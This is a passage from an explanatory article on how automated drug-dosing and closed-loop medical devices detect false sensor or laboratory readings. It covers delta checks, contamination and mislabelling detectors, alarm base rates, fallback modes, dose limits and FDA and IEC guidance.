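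The ADVOCATE teams plan some safeguards against bad decisions. Updoc, one of the three companies, is separating the language model from a set of rules written by clinicians, which must approve every proposed action. Stanford University is building a supervisory system to look for unsafe recommendations and out-of-distribution behaviour. The rules would stop a language model from inventing a dose, but they could still allow it to raise a diuretic dose at a recorded potassium of 4.0 when the true value is 3.0. The supervisory system would have the same difficulty if it had only the same record.

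## Detecting a false reading

A program can detect a false reading from the number alone only if the value is impossible. A potassium of 6.4 mmol/L is possible, so the program has to compare it with something else, such as the patient's last result, another test from the same tube or a second sensor. The choice of comparison largely determines which errors the program can find.

### Limits on value and speed of change

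A range check rejects implausibly high or low readings. An arterial line may read 0 mmHg when the tubing disconnects and about 300 while a nurse flushes it. Limits of 20 and 200 would catch both errors, but not the raised transducer that turned a true pressure of 85 into a reading of 70, because 70 is also a plausible pressure.

A slope check rejects readings that change faster than a set limit. If the limit for glucose is 0.3 mmol/L a minute, a jump of 4 mmol/L in five minutes fails, since the most allowed in that time is 1.5. But a sensor that drifts upwards by 0.05 mmol/L a minute passes every time, and after an hour it reads 3 mmol/L too high.

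Programs can also smooth out brief spikes. If five successive pressure readings are 70, 71, 20, 70 and 69, their average is 60, which could prompt an unnecessary dose, but their median is 70. One or two false readings barely change a median of five. However, the median also doesn't show a real collapse until three of the five readings are low, which delays detection by two seconds if readings come every second, or by two minutes with an arm cuff that measures once a minute.

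Felippe and colleagues include both kinds of check in their five minimum requirements for preparing a blood pressure signal before a controller uses it:

1. checks on range and slope
2. rejection of outliers over a short window
3. signal-quality scores that both the algorithm and the clinician can see
4. reliable timestamps
5. explicit rules for missing data

Timestamps matter because a slope is the change between readings divided by the time between them. If two readings taken five minutes apart reach the controller one minute apart, and the controller uses the arrival times, a fall in pressure looks five times as fast as it was.

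Felippe and colleagues also want researchers to report how many readings their filters threw out. A trial that discards a tenth of its readings as artefacts can report excellent control in the rest, even if the patient was in most danger when the discarded readings were taken.

### Comparing a result with the previous one

Laboratories often compare a new result with the same patient's last one, a method they call the delta check. One way to set the limit is the reference change value (RCV), the largest percentage change that ordinary variation would usually produce:

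RCV = 1.41 × *z* × √(CVa² + CVi²).

CVa is the analytical variation, or how much repeated measurements of the same sample differ. CVi is the within-person variation, or how much the true value varies in a person whose health is stable. Both are percentages. The formula includes 1.41, the square root of 2, because both the old and new results vary. If *z* is 1.96, ordinary variation exceeds the limit about 5% of the time.

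For potassium, illustrative values of 1.5% for CVa and 4% for CVi give

1.41 × 1.96 × √(2.25 + 16) ≈ 11.8%.

A patient whose last potassium was 4.0 mmol/L would therefore exceed the limit with a new result above about 4.5 or below about 3.5.

A stable person's potassium would seldom change by more than 12%, but hospital patients are often not stable, so a change of this size doesn't show that the new result is false. Diuretics, failing kidneys and potassium in a drip all cause real changes this large. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* (Hong, Cho and colleagues, 2020) applied the formula to almost 492,000 pairs of inpatient results from 17 tests. Its limit for potassium was 13.3%, and 18% of potassium pairs exceeded it, where ordinary variation alone would account for 5%. For glucose, 46% of pairs exceeded the limit.

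Nobody could investigate that many alarms. The same hospital's existing rule flagged potassium only when it changed by about 1.2 mmol/L, which happened in 1.8% of inpatient pairs. But if a patient's true potassium stays at 3.0 and burst red cells raise the new result to 4.0, the wider limit misses the error. If the true value falls from 4.0 to 3.0 and burst cells add 1.0, the new result is still 4.0, so no delta check on potassium can find the error.

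Comparing several tests at once catches more false readings than comparing one. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, tried this on 43 reports that staff at a Barcelona hospital had found to be wrong. Infusion fluid had contaminated 31 of them, and 12 were mislabelled. The limits for potassium, a fall of 19% or a rise of 22%, caught 27 of the 42 reports that included it. Glucose caught 21 of the 31 contaminated reports but only 3 of the 12 mislabelled ones. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, caught 10 of the 12 mislabelled reports. Potassium, albumin, creatinine, glucose and haemoglobin together caught all 43.

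The researchers set each limit so that 10% of the hospital's results would fall outside it. If the five tests varied independently, about 41% of reports would have at least one result outside its limit, though the real figure is probably lower because the tests tend to change together. Staff had already caught all 43 errors, so the study can't show how well the limits detect errors that staff miss. 45% of the potassium results had no earlier result from the same patient to compare with.

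*Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017), the largest study of what happens after these alarms, covered 4,505 episodes at 49 laboratories. Staff found a problem with the test in 234 of them, or about 5%. Interference accounted for 77, contamination for 62, clotting for 51 and mislabelling for 12. Most of the other alarms reflected real changes from illness, treatment or transfusion. Laboratories reported more than half of the results without correction or comment. They took some action on 86% of the alarms for haemoglobin and potassium, but on 47% of those for glucose, the test in which contamination has killed patients. The study covered only results that set off an alarm, so it can't measure how many errors the alarms missed.

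Delta checks are also much better at detecting the start of an error than its continuation. Almost any delta check would have flagged Keith's first contaminated reading, though staff had a ready explanation for it. Under the Barcelona limits for glucose (a fall of 37% or a rise of 68%), only one of the next four readings, the drop from 19.9 to 11.1, would have triggered another alarm. After that, the program would have been comparing one contaminated sample with another.

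### Why most alarms are false

If false readings are rare, most of an accurate check's alarms can be wrong. Suppose 1 in 1,000 readings is false, and the check flags 95% of the false readings (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the true ones (its specificity). In a million readings, it flags 950 of the 1,000 false ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 true ones. Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

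The same check looks far better where errors are common:

| Share of readings that are false | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. If 1 reading in 1,000 is false, this check would raise about three false alarms a day and one correct alarm about every four days. Limiting false alarms to one a month would require a specificity of nearly 99.99%. Successive readings resemble one another, so the alarms would tend to cluster, and a user might have several days without any and then many in one night.

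The published share of a detector's alarms that were correct means little unless researchers tested the detector on test results with a realistic rate of errors. Many don't, because collecting enough real errors takes years.

### Scoring the quality of a signal

A signal-quality score is based on the raw waveform instead of the number the monitor calculates from it. With an arterial line, a program can check whether each pulse has a normal shape and whether the pulses match the heartbeats on an electrocardiogram. The program combines these checks into a score, and the controller stops using readings when the score is too low. Programs that detect lead noise in defibrillators check the heart's electrical signal in a similar way.

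These scores are best suited to faults that distort the waveform, such as movement, a loose connection or a clot that flattens each pulse. Felippe and colleagues consider most arterial line problems detectable through waveform checks and standard line-care procedures. Only the procedures would help with a transducer at the wrong height, because that error moves the whole waveform up or down without changing its shape.

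A low score can also come from the patient's condition. Finger-cuff signals weaken in shock and during treatment with vasopressors. Felippe and colleagues warn that the signal may deteriorate just when the controller relies on it most. If designers set the cut-off too high, the program will discard more readings from very sick patients than from stable ones.

### Agreement between sensors

A second sensor can reveal a plausible but false value, which range checks and waveform scores often miss, though it can't reveal a small error. If the ordinary errors of each glucose sensor are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.9 mmol/L, the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of about 1.3 mmol/L. To avoid flagging more than 5% of normal pairs, the program has to accept differences of up to 2.5 mmol/L.

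When two sensors disagree by more than that, at least one is probably wrong, but the program can't determine which. Averaging the readings can be dangerous. If the true glucose is 6 mmol/L and the sensors read 6 and 12, the average of 9 would still lead to extra insulin. Blauw and colleagues note that averaging reduces large errors overall but can include a bad sensor's reading in the estimate. They suggest asking the user for a finger-prick test when the sensors disagree. With three sensors, a program could use the middle value, but few people would want to wear three.

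Using two glucose sensors also helps when someone replaces one, because a new sensor may need hours to settle. In Blauw and colleagues' experience, this sometimes took more than 12 hours. In 2016, when they wrote, developers had not agreed on whether the extra safety of a second sensor was worth the inconvenience.

Sensors that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. If an arterial line reads 0 mmHg but a finger oximeter still shows a strong pulse, the line has almost certainly come loose. Two pressure transducers mounted on the same pole would give the same wrong reading if the pole were at the wrong height.

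### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A controller that predicts the patient's response to treatment can check each reading against its prediction. Suppose a patient's glucose is 11 mmol/L, the pump gives 2 units of insulin and the model predicts a fall to 6 over the next few hours. If the reading is still 11 then, the residual, which is the reading minus the prediction, is 5. An alarm sounds when the residual is larger than the model's usual errors.

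Howsmon and colleagues' program for detecting failed infusion sites makes this kind of comparison. It detected 88% of failures with a closed loop. When the researchers later analysed the part of their trial without one, the program detected 11 of 15 failures (73%) and gave slightly more false alarms. With so few failures, the difference could be due to chance.

The residual doesn't identify the cause. Glucose may stay high because the insulin leaked, the sensor reads too high, the person ate something, or an infection has made the insulin less effective. The staff in Patel's simulation had much the same evidence, and most chose to give more insulin.

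Adding up residuals can reveal a drift too small to notice in any one reading. If 20 readings are each 0.5 mmol/L above the prediction, the total is 10 mmol/L, while 20 random errors with a standard deviation of 0.9 mmol/L would typically total about 4 mmol/L in either direction. But many models adjust to recent readings, so if the sensor drifts slowly enough, the predictions drift with it and the residuals stay small. A sensor that has always read 3 mmol/L too high adds nothing to the residuals if the model learned from that sensor.

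Laboratories use a similar method to monitor their analysers. If the average potassium of several hundred successive patients starts to rise, a fault in the analyser is more likely than a real change in the patients. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes a comparison on six tumour markers, in which a neural network reduced the number of results affected before an error was detected by an average of 62% compared with the traditional method. These methods detect a faulty analyser but not a problem with a single sample, and they can mistake a change in the kinds of patients a hospital treats for a fault.

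### Samples contaminated with infusion fluid

Infusion fluid changes many results together, so a pattern across several tests can be more revealing than any one value. The mixing formula gives these results for a sample contaminated with 0.9% saline, which contains 154 mmol/L each of sodium and chloride:

| Test | True value | 10% saline | 20% saline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 140 | 141 | 143 |
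| Chloride (mmol/L) | 104 | 109 | 114 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Calcium (mmol/L) | 2.40 | 2.16 | 1.92 |
| Albumin (g/L) | 40 | 36 | 32 |

At 10% dilution, the fall in potassium is within the illustrative 12% limit. Even at 20%, illness could explain each value on its own, but a rise in chloride while potassium, calcium and albumin all fall by a fifth strongly suggests dilution.

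People are not good at spotting blood samples contaminated with intravenous fluid. *Intravenous fluid-induced specimen contamination and detection strategies in clinical laboratories* (Shean, Maucione and Spies, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 928,000 basic metabolic panels, a common set of eight blood tests. The contaminated samples that staff caught contained about 18% to 24% infusion fluid on average, and staff rarely caught contamination of around 10%.

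*Design of an algorithm for the detection of intravenous fluid contamination*, by Rios Campillo, Sanz de Pedro and colleagues, describes a program that works whichever fluid is in the tube, because it uses 11 substances that infusion fluids usually lack. It flags a sample if more than 60% of these substances have fallen by over 20% since the last result. Shean and colleagues report that its sensitivity was about 64% and its specificity about 95%. At those rates, if 1% of samples are contaminated, only about one alarm in nine would be correct.

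Newbigging and colleagues wrote separate rules to detect contamination by each fluid. The saline rule combines high chloride, a fall in protein and a low anion gap (sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate). In six months of use at a large hospital, 92% of its alarms were correct. But the rules flagged only 0.03% to 0.07% of samples, and they probably miss milder contamination.

Contamination with glucose solutions is harder to detect because much smaller amounts are dangerous. Baron and colleagues derived a rule that flags a glucose above about 44 mmol/L with an anion gap below about 15. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* reports that this rule found only 14 of 43 contaminated samples with glucose above 28. The rule would not have flagged the 24.7 of the woman in Sinha's case or Keith's 19.9. Rules based on dilution would also have missed such mild contamination.

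Machine learning can detect milder contamination. Spies and colleagues trained a program on more than 2.5 million metabolic panels. Experts reviewed 100 of its alarms and agreed with 78, including 58 that the laboratory's usual checks had missed. However, the program flagged only 3% of simulated samples with 10% saline.

The group's next program, described in *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025), combined several models and was much more sensitive. On data from the group's own institution, it had a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 99.3%. On outside data, sensitivity rose to 100% and specificity fell to 98.0%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that falls when many alarms are false, dropped from 0.747 to 0.387. These figures imply that about two thirds of the alarms were correct on the internal data, but only about 15% on the outside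 data. The lower specificity and a lower rate of contamination would together account for the drop.

Some of these "false" alarms may have been correct. The program flagged 2.5% of panels over a year, while the laboratory's existing process identified 0.1% as contaminated. Shean and colleagues point out that there is no definitive test for contamination, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from false alarms and how much from errors the experts missed.

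Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, applied the approach to haemoglobin, platelets and white cells at two American centres. They trained a separate model at each centre, on about 278,000 and 946,000 sets of results, half of which they had diluted by calculation to imitate contamination. They then tested each model on 1,000 randomly chosen real cases that experts had labelled. About 81% of the alarms were correct, but the models found only 40% of the contaminated samples at one centre and 35% at the other.

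The results suggest that some patients are treated because of contaminated samples. In 2024, between 6% and 9% of the transfusions that the researchers could assess followed a probably contaminated sample and may have been unnecessary. Reviewers agreed with that judgement in 158 of 165 test cases.

A hospital couldn't use these models to stop such a transfusion, because the models need the patient's next blood count as well as the previous one. The recovery in the next count is often the best evidence that the low count was false, but by then the patient may already have received the blood. Maucione told ConsultantLive that more of the alarms would have to be correct before anyone used such a model to delay blood. Neither centre tested its model on the other's patients.

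### Blood from the wrong patient

Unlike a contaminated tube, which contains diluted blood from the right person, a mislabelled tube may contain healthy blood from someone else. The best clues to mislabelling are measurements that stay steady in one person but differ between people, such as the average size of red cells. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, which drew on almost 800,000 samples from one German hospital, found this measurement among the most useful, but in the much smaller Barcelona study it caught only 4 of 12 mislabelled reports.

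Tortosa-Carreres, Vañó-Bellver and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model for accurate detection*, trained a model on the changes in 16 routine blood measurements since the patient's last tests. They tested it on two outside groups of 800 and 460 samples. Sensitivity was at least 90% and specificity was 98% to 99%. The model also did better than ordinary delta checks on the researchers' internal data.

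In the test groups, 5% of samples were mislabelled, a far higher rate than a hospital would normally have. At that rate, 70% to 83% of the alarms would be correct. If 1 sample in 1,000 were mislabelled, only 4% to 8% would be correct with the same sensitivity and specificity. The two groups together contained only about 63 mislabelled samples, and the researchers had simulated half of them. Simulated swaps may be easier to detect than real ones if they pair very different patients, since real mix-ups often involve patients on the same ward with similar illnesses.

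Other groups have found the same difficulty. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes a model that Graham and colleagues developed for mainly young patients. When they simulated a realistic error rate, the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 1% to 67%, depending on the alarm threshold. A high threshold makes each alarm more likely to be correct but lets more mislabelled tubes through. In the largest external test the review describes, Seok and colleagues tested their models on 215,339 tumour marker results from three independent laboratories. The models outperformed conventional delta checks, though performance varied between markers and laboratories.

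### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain doses

A common way to detect out-of-distribution inputs to a learned dosing system is to measure how far a patient's results are from the training data, taking into account how the results normally vary together. For two measurements that are *a* and *b* standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation ρ, the squared distance (the Mahalanobis distance) is

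*D*² = (*a*² − 2ρ*ab* + *b*²) / (1 − ρ²).

Haemoglobin and the volume of red cells in the blood normally rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.9 and both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance, *D*², is about 2.4, which is unremarkable. If one is instead 1.5 standard deviations above average and the other 1.5 below, *D*² is 45, although neither value is unusual by itself. Farrell used a method of this general kind to find odd combinations in routine chemistry results. But in Tortosa-Carreres and colleagues' internal data, their trained model was better than a Mahalanobis-based check at finding mislabelled blood samples.

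A large distance means only that the patient is unlike those in the training data. The cause could be a bad sample or a rare disease. A false reading may also shrink the distance by making a patient look more typical, for example if a true potassium of 2.5 reads as 4.0.

Designers can also estimate how uncertain the recommended dose is. One method is to train several models on different parts of the data and compare the doses they recommend. If five models recommend between 4 and 5 units of insulin, they broadly agree. If their recommendations range from 0 to 12 units, the system has little basis for choosing a dose.

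This measures the models' uncertainty about what to do for a patient with these readings, not whether the readings are true. All five models would receive Keith's false glucose of 15.1, and since high glucose is common in sepsis, they might agree closely on the wrong dose. Contamination and mislabelling detectors have been tested externally, but few comparable tests of uncertainty estimates in dosing systems have been published.

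### When a true emergency looks like an error

Sudden, extreme changes are good evidence of a fault, but cardiac arrest, heavy bleeding and severe allergic reactions cause them too. A strict filter can therefore reject true readings from the patients who most need treatment, and the usual accuracy figures may not reveal this. If 1 true reading in 200 comes from an emergency, a filter that rejects all of those but no other true readings has a specificity of 99.5%, because it rejects only 0.5% of true readings.

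When a patient is bleeding, a real change in the blood can closely resemble a contaminated sample. Doctors may give the patient several litres of saline, which dilutes the blood in the body much as contamination dilutes it in the tube. In both cases, haemoglobin, platelets and white cells fall together. Shean and colleagues cite a controlled study in which one litre of saline significantly lowered haemoglobin and white cells. A program that rejected results with this pattern as contaminated could delay a transfusion for someone who was bleeding to death.

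In Maucione and colleagues' study, the models wrongly flagged 0.5% and 0.3% of uncontaminated samples among randomly chosen cases at the two centres, but about 8% at both among patients who received a transfusion. Severe illness is one possible reason. Another is that a transfusion raises the next haemoglobin, which then looks like the recovery that follows a contaminated sample. A wrongly dismissed result matters most for these patients, yet the problem wasn't apparent from the overall specificity. Researchers should therefore report how often a filter rejects true readings during emergencies, separately from its average.

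Signals from other sensors can sometimes show whether a reading is false. If blood pressure really collapses, the oximeter's pulse signal usually weakens and the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath falls. If only the pressure reading drops, a loose line is more likely. Waiting a minute can also separate brief artefacts from real events, but a patient in cardiac arrest needs treatment immediately.

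Laboratories avoid part of the problem by checking extreme results instead of discarding them as errors. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, guidance from Croatia's society for laboratory medicine, advises against letting a computer release critical values automatically. A person has to check each one and report it to the clinician immediately. This suits a potassium result of 6.4 mmol/L, which needs someone's attention whether it comes from a refrigerated tube or failing kidneys. There may be nobody awake to check an insulin pump's readings at night, so the pump's designers have to decide in advance how it will respond to a reading that might be false.

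## What the system does once it doubts a reading

When a check flags a reading, the system still has to set a dose for the next minute, even if that dose is zero. A doctor who doubts a potassium result can usually leave the treatment unchanged and send another sample. An infusion pump has to carry on, slow down or stop in the meantime, and any of these can hurt the patient.

### The options and their dangers

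Repeating the measurement is the simplest response. An arm cuff can inflate again within a minute, and if movement caused the false reading, the next one will probably be right. Repeating doesn't help if the new reading has the same fault, as every sample from Keith's arterial line did. A second source, such as a finger-prick test, avoids this problem, but a machine may not have one unless a person provides it. Blauw and colleagues recommend that an insulin system request a finger-prick test after a set period of up to 24 hours, when glucose is normal and steady. This can reveal a biased sensor even if none of its readings has looked wrong.

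Until a new measurement arrives, the controller can keep using the last value or keep giving the last dose. The two can lead to very different treatment. A PID controller that keeps using a low pressure reading will go on raising the dose through integral wind-up, whereas holding the dose leaves the pump at its current rate.

Keeping the current dose is usually safer, but that dose may have been a response to a false reading. If a phenylephrine pump ran at about 30 mL/h for ten minutes and jumped to 60 just before the cuff failed, returning to 30 makes more sense than staying at 60.

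The danger of stopping depends on the treatment:

| Treatment | Effect of wrongly stopping or withholding it | Time before serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid infusion for pain | Pain returns | Usually no serious harm |
| Insulin | Glucose rises, and ketoacidosis may follow | Hours |
| Norepinephrine | Blood pressure may collapse | Minutes |
| Shock for ventricular fibrillation | The patient usually dies | Seconds to minutes |

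Patients can usually tolerate a short pause in insulin because the insulin already under the skin keeps working. Norepinephrine has no such reserve, and the body removes about half of it every two to three minutes, so only about a quarter remains five minutes after the pump stops.

When an oxygen reading is in doubt, stopping an opioid infusion is generally safer than continuing it. Opioids can slow a patient's breathing, so a pump may stop the infusion when the oxygen reading falls. If the finger sensor has slipped off, the patient loses some pain relief, but continuing the drug when the fall is real could be fatal.

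A preset rate, the usual fallback for insulin pumps, suits norepinephrine less well. A patient's need for the drug can change greatly within hours, so a rate that was right in the morning may be far too low or too high by evening. The average dose over the last few minutes is probably a better fallback, though it becomes less reliable the longer the dropout lasts.

Some experimental insulin systems can also try to reverse an overdose by giving glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. But the decision to give glucagon depends on the same sensor. Blauw and colleagues cite a study in which glucagon was less effective at preventing low glucose when falsely high readings delayed it.

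The device can also call a clinician, but it still needs a safe way to treat the patient until someone arrives. If a patient can tolerate only three minutes without norepinephrine and a nurse takes five to reach the bed, an alarm alone will not keep the patient safe.

### When waiting is better than acting

Whether to wait depends on how likely the reading is to be false and how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the reading is false. *L*(act) is the loss from acting on a false reading, and *L*(wait) is the loss from delaying treatment when the reading is true. The expected losses are

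acting: *p* × *L*(act)

waiting: (1 − *p*) × *L*(wait).

Waiting is better when its expected loss is smaller, which happens when

*p* > *L*(wait) / (*L*(wait) + *L*(act)).

The losses in these examples are invented:

| Decision | *L*(wait) | *L*(act) | Wait if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give extra insulin for a high glucose reading | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Suspend insulin for a low glucose reading | 10 | 1 | 91% |
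| Give a shock for apparent ventricular fibrillation | 50 | 1 | 98% |

An insulin pump should be much quicker to distrust a high glucose reading than a low one, even though both come from the same sensor. A defibrillator should give the shock even if the signal has a 95% chance of being noise, because an unnecessary shock is much less harmful than untreated fibrillation.

An alarm from an accurate detector may not be enough to justify waiting. In the earlier example, where 1 in 1,000 readings was false, only 8.7% of the detector's alarms were correct. That is just below the 9.1% threshold for extra insulin, so the pump should still act. If 1 in 100 readings were false, 49% of alarms would be correct. The pump should then wait, but the defibrillator should still act.

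The rule is easier to apply using odds. Waiting is the better choice if the odds that the reading is false are greater than *L*(wait) divided by *L*(act). For the stable patient with a high potassium result, the invented odds were 5 to 1 that it was false. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the doctor should wait for a second sample. If delay were ten times as harmful as unnecessary treatment, she should treat immediately, even though the result is probably false.

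### What the rule leaves out

The formula assumes that waiting will reveal whether the reading was false. If a repeat test exposes only a fraction *q* of false readings, the device will eventually act on the rest, and the threshold becomes

*L*(wait) / (*L*(wait) + *q* × *L*(act)).

With losses of 1 and 10, the threshold rises from 9% to 17% if the test exposes half of false readings (*q* = 0.5), and to 50% if it exposes only a tenth. If it exposes none, waiting only delays treatment. Another sample from a contaminated line would expose almost no false readings, while a finger-prick test would expose many more.

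The length of the delay also matters, because a faster test makes it worthwhile to check readings that are probably true. Suppose each minute of waiting does 0.1 units of harm when the reading is true, and acting on a false reading does 10. With a blood gas analyser that returns a result in five minutes, checking is worthwhile if the probability that the reading is false is above about 5%. With a laboratory that takes an hour, that probability must be above about 38%.

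Many treatments also allow a partial dose. If harm rose in direct proportion to the error in the dose, a partial dose would never be better than the better of the two extremes. But harm often rises faster than that, since a small insulin error may be harmless and a large one fatal. If it rises with the square of the error, the best fraction of the full dose is

(1 − *p*) × *L*(wait) / [(1 − *p*) × *L*(wait) + *p* × *L*(act)].

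With a 20% chance that a high glucose reading is false, and losses of 1 and 10, this gives about 29% of the full dose. The expected loss is 0.57 for this partial dose, 0.8 for waiting and 2.0 for the full dose. This compromise doesn't suit a defibrillator, because a shock that is too weak may not stop the fibrillation.

The simple rule also doesn't account for the harm that waiting can do when a false reading hides the opposite problem. Keith's readings were high while his glucose was dangerously low, so withholding insulin would have been right, but he also needed sugar.

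The biggest practical difficulty is that designers rarely have good estimates of the losses, which differ between patients. A mistake that is minor for a healthy adult may be serious for a frail one. Even a rough estimate helps, though, because it makes designers consider the two mistakes separately instead of choosing one threshold for every alarm.

### Limits that work without detecting the fault

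A controller can't wait if nothing has flagged the reading. Dose limits reduce harm even when the fault goes unnoticed. The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices recommends that manufacturers consider several kinds of limit.

A cap on each dose is the most basic safeguard, but repeated doses can still add up to a large total. The Singapore system for treating low blood pressure could give 50 micrograms of phenylephrine every 30 seconds. If a false low reading persisted, the patient would receive 500 micrograms in ten doses over less than five minutes. A cumulative cap of 500 micrograms in ten minutes would then stop further doses. A patient whose pressure had really collapsed might need more, so the device should alert the anaesthetist before it reaches the cap.

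The FDA says the cumulative total should include treatment that the body has not yet responded to. Insulin pumps already do this when they count insulin on board.

Limiting how fast the dose can change gives people more time to notice a problem. If a controller can raise norepinephrine by at most 10% a minute, a false low reading that lasts one minute adds no more than 10% to the dose. However, the controller then needs more than seven minutes to double the dose in a real emergency. With the same limit on reductions, a patient with a falsely high reading still receives at least 73% of the original dose after three minutes.

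Some treatments need a minimum as well as a maximum. The FDA's example is a machine that delivers oxygen and anaesthetic gas. The mixture should never contain less than 21% oxygen, about the level in ordinary air. The machine should keep to that minimum whether or not a reading is correct.

The system should use an old value only for a limited time. A rough limit is the largest error the patient can tolerate divided by how fast the true value can change. If glucose can change by 0.1 mmol/L a minute and an error of 1.5 mmol/L is tolerable, a reading remains usable for 15 minutes, which is within the 10 to 20 minutes that Blauw and colleagues allow before a pump returns to its preset rate. If blood pressure can fall by 10 mmHg a minute and the tolerable error is 5 mmHg, the limit is 30 seconds, so a cuff that measures once a minute is too slow even when it works perfectly.

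Reaching a limit is also evidence that something is wrong, though it doesn't identify the cause. The FDA recommends that the system warn the user when a pump stays at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.

### What the alarm should tell people

A message such as "sensor error" leaves a nurse to work out what has happened while the patient may be deteriorating. A better message would be: "Arterial pressure unreliable for 40 seconds. Pulse wave flat, oximeter pulse normal. Norepinephrine held at 8 mL/h. Check the line." The nurse then knows which reading is in doubt, why, and what the pump is doing.

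The FDA recommends something similar. If a sensor disconnects, for example, the device might continue the drug at a preset level. It should notify the user and show the reason for the change, the amount of drug already given, the recent vital signs and how to fix the problem. The screen should also clearly show the current mode, because a nurse who thinks the loop is still working may not adjust the dose by hand.

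Some problems never set off an ordinary alarm because the controller keeps the reading normal. If a patient is slowly bleeding, the controller may hold blood pressure at 65 mmHg by giving more and more norepinephrine. The FDA warns that this can delay recognition that a patient is deteriorating, and it recommends showing current and past doses, with alarms where necessary.

Restarting automation creates another risk. Suppose a nurse injects 4 units of insulin while the loop is off. If nobody enters that dose, the controller will omit it from its estimate of insulin on board and may give another 4 units for the same high glucose. If each unit lowers glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, the unrecorded dose would eventually lower it by a further 10 mmol/L. The FDA therefore recommends that, before resuming, the device ask the user what treatment they gave.

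### What the FDA and the IEC ask for

Under the guidance, manufacturers should consider brief and persistent artefacts, drift, delays, communication failures and interference from other treatments. They should also establish how the controller responds to poor signals and missing data. If they use a monitor or pump already on the market, they should check its recalls and incident reports.

*Device companies urge FDA to refine guidance on PCLC devices* (Eglovitch, 2022) reports that some companies responded to the FDA's draft guidance by asking for more examples of risks from poor sensor performance.

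The guidance defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. Manufacturers should describe each fallback mode, and the device must not interfere with a user who needs to take over. If the fallback depends on a person, manufacturers should consider how quickly that person can react, whether they can reach the controls and how much training they need.

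The fallback mode is sensible, but a plausible false reading, such as one from a transducer at the wrong height, may never trigger it. The dose limits are then the main protection, and they may not help if the wrong dose is within them.

The guidance is not binding. "Should" means the agency recommends something, and a manufacturer can take another approach that meets the legal requirements. Manufacturers also decide which recommendations apply to their device, though they have to justify those decisions when they seek permission to sell it.

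The guidance refers many technical details to IEC 60601-1-10, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The consolidated edition, *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), covers the design and testing of closed-loop controllers, with sections on alarms, logging and disturbances. Unlike the guidance, it uses "shall" for steps a manufacturer must take to comply. According to the Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, manufacturers must analyse the device's worst-case behaviour and, where necessary, restrict the range of its outputs.

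The final draft of IEC's 2020 amendment requires a device to log its target, its output, the measured value and any other patient measurement the controller uses. Investigators need all of these to reconstruct an overdose, because they can't tell from the doses alone whether the controller calculated wrongly or responded correctly to a false reading.

The standard doesn't cover every machine that changes treatment. Under the draft, a device that only stops an opioid infusion when the patient's oxygen level falls is not a physiologic closed loop, because it doesn't control that level. A device that also restarts the infusion when the level recovers does count as a closed loop. The distinction makes engineering sense, but a false oxygen reading can interrupt treatment with either device.

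In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible. The Johner Institute notes that the regulation puts closed-loop treatment devices in class III, the highest risk class, and that the EU had not yet harmonised the IEC standard under the regulation. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers.

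A rule about single faults may be too narrow for false readings. Keith received insulin because someone attached the wrong bag and later checks missed the mistake. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how faults might interact as well as each fault alone, which is closer to how such accidents happen.

### The gap for machine learning

The guidance is not intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and it advises manufacturers to discuss their designs and test plans with the agency. It still asks them to describe the model and how they trained it, explain how they split the data between training and testing, and state whether the patients in the data resemble those who will use the device. None of this shows how the model will respond to a believable but false potassium result.

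IEC's standard explicitly covers neural networks, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by replacing a formula with a learned model. But some of the standard's methods are harder to apply to a learned model, because engineers have no formula for working out how the model will respond to a false reading.

Later regulatory documents fill part of the gap. In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on plans for updating AI-enabled devices after they go on sale, and in January 2025 it published draft guidance on their whole life cycle, including testing and monitoring for changes in performance. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. These documents are general, so a company building a learned norepinephrine controller would still have to work out how long to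 hold the dose when the arterial line fails.

### Testing with simulated faults

Clinical trials are a poor way to test rare sensor faults. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* presents a patient model for testing automated fluid systems. It argues that data from limited animal and clinical studies may not test closed-loop devices comprehensively enough. The FDA accepts computer models as a supplement to these studies, and in some cases as an alternative.

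Researchers can vary the parameters of a mathematical model of the body and run the controller on each version, as with the virtual patients for anaesthesia pumps. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes this method. For a blood pressure loop, the parameters might include how strongly a patient responds to norepinephrine and how quickly the drug takes effect.

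The researchers can then add faults. The FDA gives sensor noise, signal dropout and pump failure as examples, and recommends a structured way of choosing worst-case conditions. A useful test would also include believable errors, such as a constant error of 15 mmHg or a drift of 1 mmHg a minute. Testing 1,000 virtual patients with five kinds of fault, each at three sizes, would take 15,000 runs, which a computer could complete without endangering anyone.

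Simulation also avoids the blood pressure trials' reliance on the controller's own sensor, because the program calculates the virtual patient's true pressure.

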